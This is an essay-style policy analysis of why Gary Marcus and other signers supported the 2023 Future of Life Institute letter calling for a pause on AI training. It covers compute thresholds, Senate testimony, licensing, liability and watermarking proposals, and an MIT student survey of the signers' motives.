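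The employees wrote that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Russell had made a similar point in February, when he said that the heads of the main AI companies wanted to disarm but could not do it unilaterally (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He blamed governments for letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", which he told AFP was "a total dereliction of duty" (Business Recorder, *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*).

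However, the employees want governments to be able to slow AI development if necessary, which leaves open who would decide when it was necessary and on what evidence. Russell's 2023 proposal would instead require a company to show that its system was safe before releasing it, so a regulator would not have to prove an emergency to stop the release.

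## Gary Marcus and other signers who doubted the pause

Like Russell, Marcus wanted controls on release, but he had a much lower opinion of the technology. He thought LLMs had little to do with AGI, and he signed because they were unreliable, popular and almost unregulated. He explained his reasons in three Substack posts within days of the letter's publication.

### Mediocre AI

Marcus published the first post, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, while the letter was still under embargo. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, had begun to worry publicly about losing control of machines that improve themselves. Marcus had amplified Hinton's concern on Twitter, and people wondered whether he had changed his mind about LLMs, but he still agreed with LeCun that they were an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI and saw no immediate prospect of machines that rapidly improve themselves.

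In the near term, Marcus was worried about "MAI risk", the risk from "Mediocre AI" that is unreliable but widely deployed, both in how many people use it and in how much access it has to the world. The company Adept had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate almost any software tool, despite their tendency to make things up. Marcus argued that risk depends less on intelligence than on power, which often comes down to access, since a "single idiot with the nuclear codes" could destroy the world.

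This argument does not depend on any forecast about AGI, so someone who thinks Marcus underrates LLMs can still accept it. But he applied it to two dangers that better models would affect differently. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does harm because it is unreliable, and a better model would do less harm. Marcus also quoted a report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, on how criminals could use LLMs for phishing and fraud. Those crimes depend on LLMs writing well, so better models would make them easier.

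The argument also gives little support to a pause on training. GPT-4 was already on the market, and a more powerful model kept in the laboratory would have had no users and, in principle, no access to the outside world. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has since weakened the assumption about outside access, because one of the models involved was an unreleased prototype.

A Google researcher asked Marcus to rank AI against other dangers, and he refused. He wrote that people shouldn't stop working on sepsis just because it kills fewer people than cancer. Bengio, by contrast, wanted to weigh risks by their size and probability. Marcus is right that lesser dangers deserve some attention, but a new regulator with a small staff would still have to decide what to examine first.

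Marcus remained less worried than Bengio about the worst outcomes. In June 2023, shortly after Bengio signed the statement on extinction, Marcus told an interviewer that he was not "that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. The Taipei Times (2023) reports that he worried more generally about people building systems they could not control very well.

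### What counts as more powerful than GPT-4

The letter became public later on the day of Marcus's first post, and he announced in a short second post that he had signed it. He supported its "spirit", which he took to mean proceeding with caution until people better understood the risks and benefits. He also asked what exactly counts as more powerful than GPT-4, and how anyone would know, since OpenAI had published no details of the model's architecture or training set.

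The Future of Life Institute's FAQ suggested a threshold based on the total computation in a training run, but this answers only part of his question. A lab can count the operations in its own training run without knowing how a competitor designed its model. But to compare that count with GPT-4's, the lab would need a figure that OpenAI had kept secret too, and FLI did not propose a number. Every lab except OpenAI would have had to guess whether its next run was allowed. A government can avoid this problem by choosing a number independent of any particular model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

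Computation is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. At a May 2023 Senate hearing where Marcus also testified, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a threshold based on computation would be the easiest to apply but might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient (*Senate Hearing 118-037*). He preferred a threshold based on capability, such as whether a model could help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs. That would be more accurate, but developers usually have to train a model before they can test what it does. A capability threshold therefore works better for deciding what a company may release than for deciding what it may train, and Marcus most wanted to regulate release.

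### The charge of hype

In his third post, *The Open Letter Controversy*, Marcus reported that promoting the letter had brought him his most viewed tweet and criticism "from practically every front imaginable". He answered that critics should judge the letter by its content, not its sponsor, and that most of them had offered no alternative. However, he overstated the signers' independence when he cited Bengio as someone who had nothing to do with FLI, since FLI had consulted Bengio on the text.

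Marcus accepted that there were "legitimate concerns about the hypey-ness" of the letter, but he did not think they weakened the case for reining in systems that companies were already releasing on an unprecedented scale.

Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru made the same criticism much more forcefully. FLI had cited their *Stochastic Parrots* paper to support its claim about "human-competitive intelligence", and Gebru complained that the paper warned against exactly such claims. Bender called the letter "just dripping with AI hype", the Mail & Guardian reports. She was concerned about people using AI to concentrate power and reproduce oppression, and about damage to the natural environment and the supply of reliable information, according to ForkLog. She did not think AI had ever been dangerous for being "too powerful".

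Yet Bender and Gebru agreed with some of the governance demands. In a joint statement with two of their co-authors, which appears in DP Tribune's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they endorsed provenance and watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021. They thought fearmongering about imagined "powerful digital minds" had overshadowed such recommendations.

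Marcus and Bender were therefore worried about many of the same things, as Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023) points out. They disagreed about whether to endorse good proposals in a text that also exaggerated what AI could do. Bender thought the exaggeration distracted from existing harms. Marcus thought there was "enough risk to go around" and that criticising people for worrying about the wrong risks helped nobody. The response to his own posts offers some evidence for each side. One reader commented that his position had been lost through his association with FLI, but his record number of views suggests that the letter also won him a larger audience.

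FLI told readers it was "OK" to think AGI was hype, because malicious people could misuse existing systems anyway. Its example was a drug-design model that researchers had used in 2022 to generate biochemical weapons. This argument, which is close to Marcus's own, is a good reason to regulate AI but a poor reason for the pause, which would not have covered a specialised model of that kind.

### A pause on deployment

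Marcus had already proposed a different pause in February 2023, in *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, an essay he wrote with the Canadian MP Michelle Rempel Garner in response to Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They wanted governments to pause "large-scale AI deployment", such as releasing an open-ended chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, until there was an effective safety framework. Research would continue under rules, and they rejected both an outright ban on it and self-regulation by the companies. They modeled the proposal on the testing of medicines, which starts with small trials and moves to larger ones only when regulators have seen enough evidence.

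At the Senate hearing, Josh Hawley asked Marcus whether he endorsed the six-month moratorium. Marcus replied that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He said the focus should be on a moratorium on deployment "until we have good safety cases", and that he did not know that anyone needed to pause the training of systems like GPT-5. He later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that a pause was not realistic. He had signed to call attention to how serious the problems were and to shift effort towards trustworthy AI.

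The other two witnesses also opposed the pause. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to spend the time on ethics and responsible technology. Altman objected to a "calendar-clock pause" because he did not know what would happen when the six months ended. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, so the pause might have had little effect on the leading lab.

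Marcus's alternative was a licence, which would require a company to submit a safety case explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms. Qualified outside reviewers would decide whether the company had addressed the risks. This is a looser test than FLI's "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", because a large enough benefit could justify a considerable risk. The licence would apply mainly to very large releases. Marcus suggested that a company might offer a system to a million or ten million people and discover its problems before offering it to 100 million. In *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), his written answers from June, he proposed that small research releases should need little more than registration.

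Releasing a system in stages is a good way to find faults that ordinary users will run into, such as bad medical advice. It is less useful against deliberate misuse, because a single propagandist with early access could reach millions of people who have never used the system. It also depends on the developer controlling how far a model spreads, and a company loses that control once it publishes the model for anyone to download.

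Marcus told the senators that within weeks of OpenAI releasing plugins for ChatGPT, outside developers had built Auto-GPT, a program that gave the model access to the internet and the ability to write source code. Auto-GPT frightened him, and a reviewer who examined only the plugins might not have predicted it. This helps explain why he also wanted a "nimble" agency to monitor systems after release, with the authority to recall them.

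### Agencies, liability and research money

Marcus had more to say about FLI's governance demands than about its pause. He wanted a national agency to coordinate existing regulators and find gaps in the law, and he suggested the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, as a starting point. Montgomery preferred to rely on existing regulators and to police particular uses of AI. Even Marcus warned the U.S. Senate about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. The rules might then do little except impose costs that only big companies could afford.

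Marcus also wanted an international agency. He told Marketplace that this was in the companies' interest, because they did not want "500 different laws in 500 different countries". In the days around the letter's release, Italy had banned ChatGPT, while the British government had said it would not have a central AI regulator. In the Senate, he suggested something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety. Such a laboratory could study dangerous systems but could not stop a company from releasing one. When Senator Chris Coons asked which international body should lead, Marcus thought the UN and UNESCO should be involved, mentioned the OECD's work, and said he was not qualified to say what the right model was.

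Marcus signed mainly because of misinformation, which also led him to the demand for liability. He told Marketplace that people could now produce convincing falsehoods on an industrial scale, and asked, "Who's liable for that?" A person can sue over a damaging lie published about them, but it is much less clear who could sue over billions of false items that damage public trust. In the United States, Section 230 also protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Marcus told the senators that generating content is fundamentally different from reproducing it, but that nobody knew for certain whether the protection covered AI.

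Hawley suggested simply letting people sue AI companies. Marcus supported litigation as one tool among several but said that it could take a decade or more. In his written answers, he asked for a framework that would make companies responsible for harm they cause indirectly, such as when others use their tools to mass-produce misinformation. He wanted licensing and watermarking so that investigators could trace the harm to its source. FLI had mainly wanted watermarks to help people tell real material from synthetic, but Marcus also wanted them as evidence of who should pay. A propagandist who removed the watermark would destroy that evidence. Marcus also did not say how careful a company would have to be to escape liability. FLI's policy brief proposed holding developers of general-purpose systems liable even if they had been careful, while IBM wanted to protect companies that had taken reasonable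 care.

Marcus expected fake news stories and images to make the 2024 American election a "train wreck." Meta later reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during that year's major elections. That figure covers only what the fact-checkers caught on one company's platforms, but it suggests that at least his timing was wrong.

Marcus disagreed with FLI about where research money should go. FLI wanted to improve existing systems, but Marcus thought generative AI was a poor basis for reasoning about human values and wanted governments to fund new kinds of AI that could do it. This follows from his scientific views, though it would also direct public money towards the kind of research he had long advocated. He also wanted copyright rules that the letter does not include. Developers would need permission to train on copyrighted work, and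 after perhaps three years, systems that could not identify and pay their sources would lose all legal access to such material.

Marcus still writes about regulation. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page lists a May 2026 commentary he wrote with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques about the lack of a good test for the 1,200 AI bills in the United States.

### What other signers told two MIT students

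Other signers had similar doubts. Within hours of the letter's publication, Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. According to ForkLog, he said he had signed "in the spirit of the letter", for the sake of transparency, coordination and better governance.

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) examined why less famous signers endorsed the letter. They wrote the paper for a course as students at MIT. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT, because they expected those messages to get through. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions. They interviewed 21 people and offered questionnaires to those who had no time to talk.

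About a quarter of the people the students contacted took part, and those who did may have had stronger or more unusual views than those who did not. The extra emails also gave MIT more weight than it had among all signers. One of the people quoted, former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed. The text mostly refers to "many" or "several" signatories without giving numbers. The study is therefore better evidence of the range of reasons people had than of how common each one was. It is probably accurate about individuals, because the participants read and approved how the students presented them.

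Almost none of these signers had much hope of a pause when they signed. Some liked the idea, including the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, who thought stepping back would be "a particularly wise decision". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Others rejected much of it. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi of Rice University "disagreed with almost every line" but valued the letter as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

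Signers who did not expect a pause must have had other aims for the letter. Some hoped it would give developers an excuse to be careful. Reiner thought it offered "some cover" to companies that wanted to slow down. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, looked to regulators instead. Perilli doubted that anyone with a chance to deliver AGI would let a group of researchers get in the way, and Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Others wanted to reach the public. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, would have been happy if the letter had drawn attention to the risks and the proposed regulations even though the moratorium failed.

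Their worries also fit the governance demands better than the pause. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more common and more convincing. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, feared that criminals would clone people's voices to fake kidnappings. Most interviewees mentioned job losses, and Winfield was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for people who moderate disturbing content. Criminals already had the tools for fraud, and six months without larger models would not have helped the moderators. A few participants worried mainly about human extinction, but many more talked about present harms.

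None of the signatories thought society could leave AI entirely to the free market, but Struckman and Kupiec found little agreement on how strict regulation should be. Perilli wanted outsiders to be able to examine a model's training data and methods, but he did not want OpenAI to stop its work and feared rules so burdensome that nobody would sell AI. Rosman thought the public did not need access to the largest models and suggested limiting model size in some fields. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wanted strong rules for industry that would not inhibit research, though he admitted this would be difficult. Phillip Isola of MIT said he would be more comfortable if AI were developed only in a research setting, but he too thought research and industry were hard to separate.

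Vardi and Isola also raised the possibility of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. Such rules would slow universities as well as companies, which conflicts with Barto's wish to leave research alone. James Koppel, a software researcher, went furthest, since he thought it unsafe to develop any system more powerful than GPT-4. He argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be enough reason to stop. Marcus had used the same figure in a thought experiment on Twitter shortly before the letter came out, but he concluded only that people should take the danger seriously.
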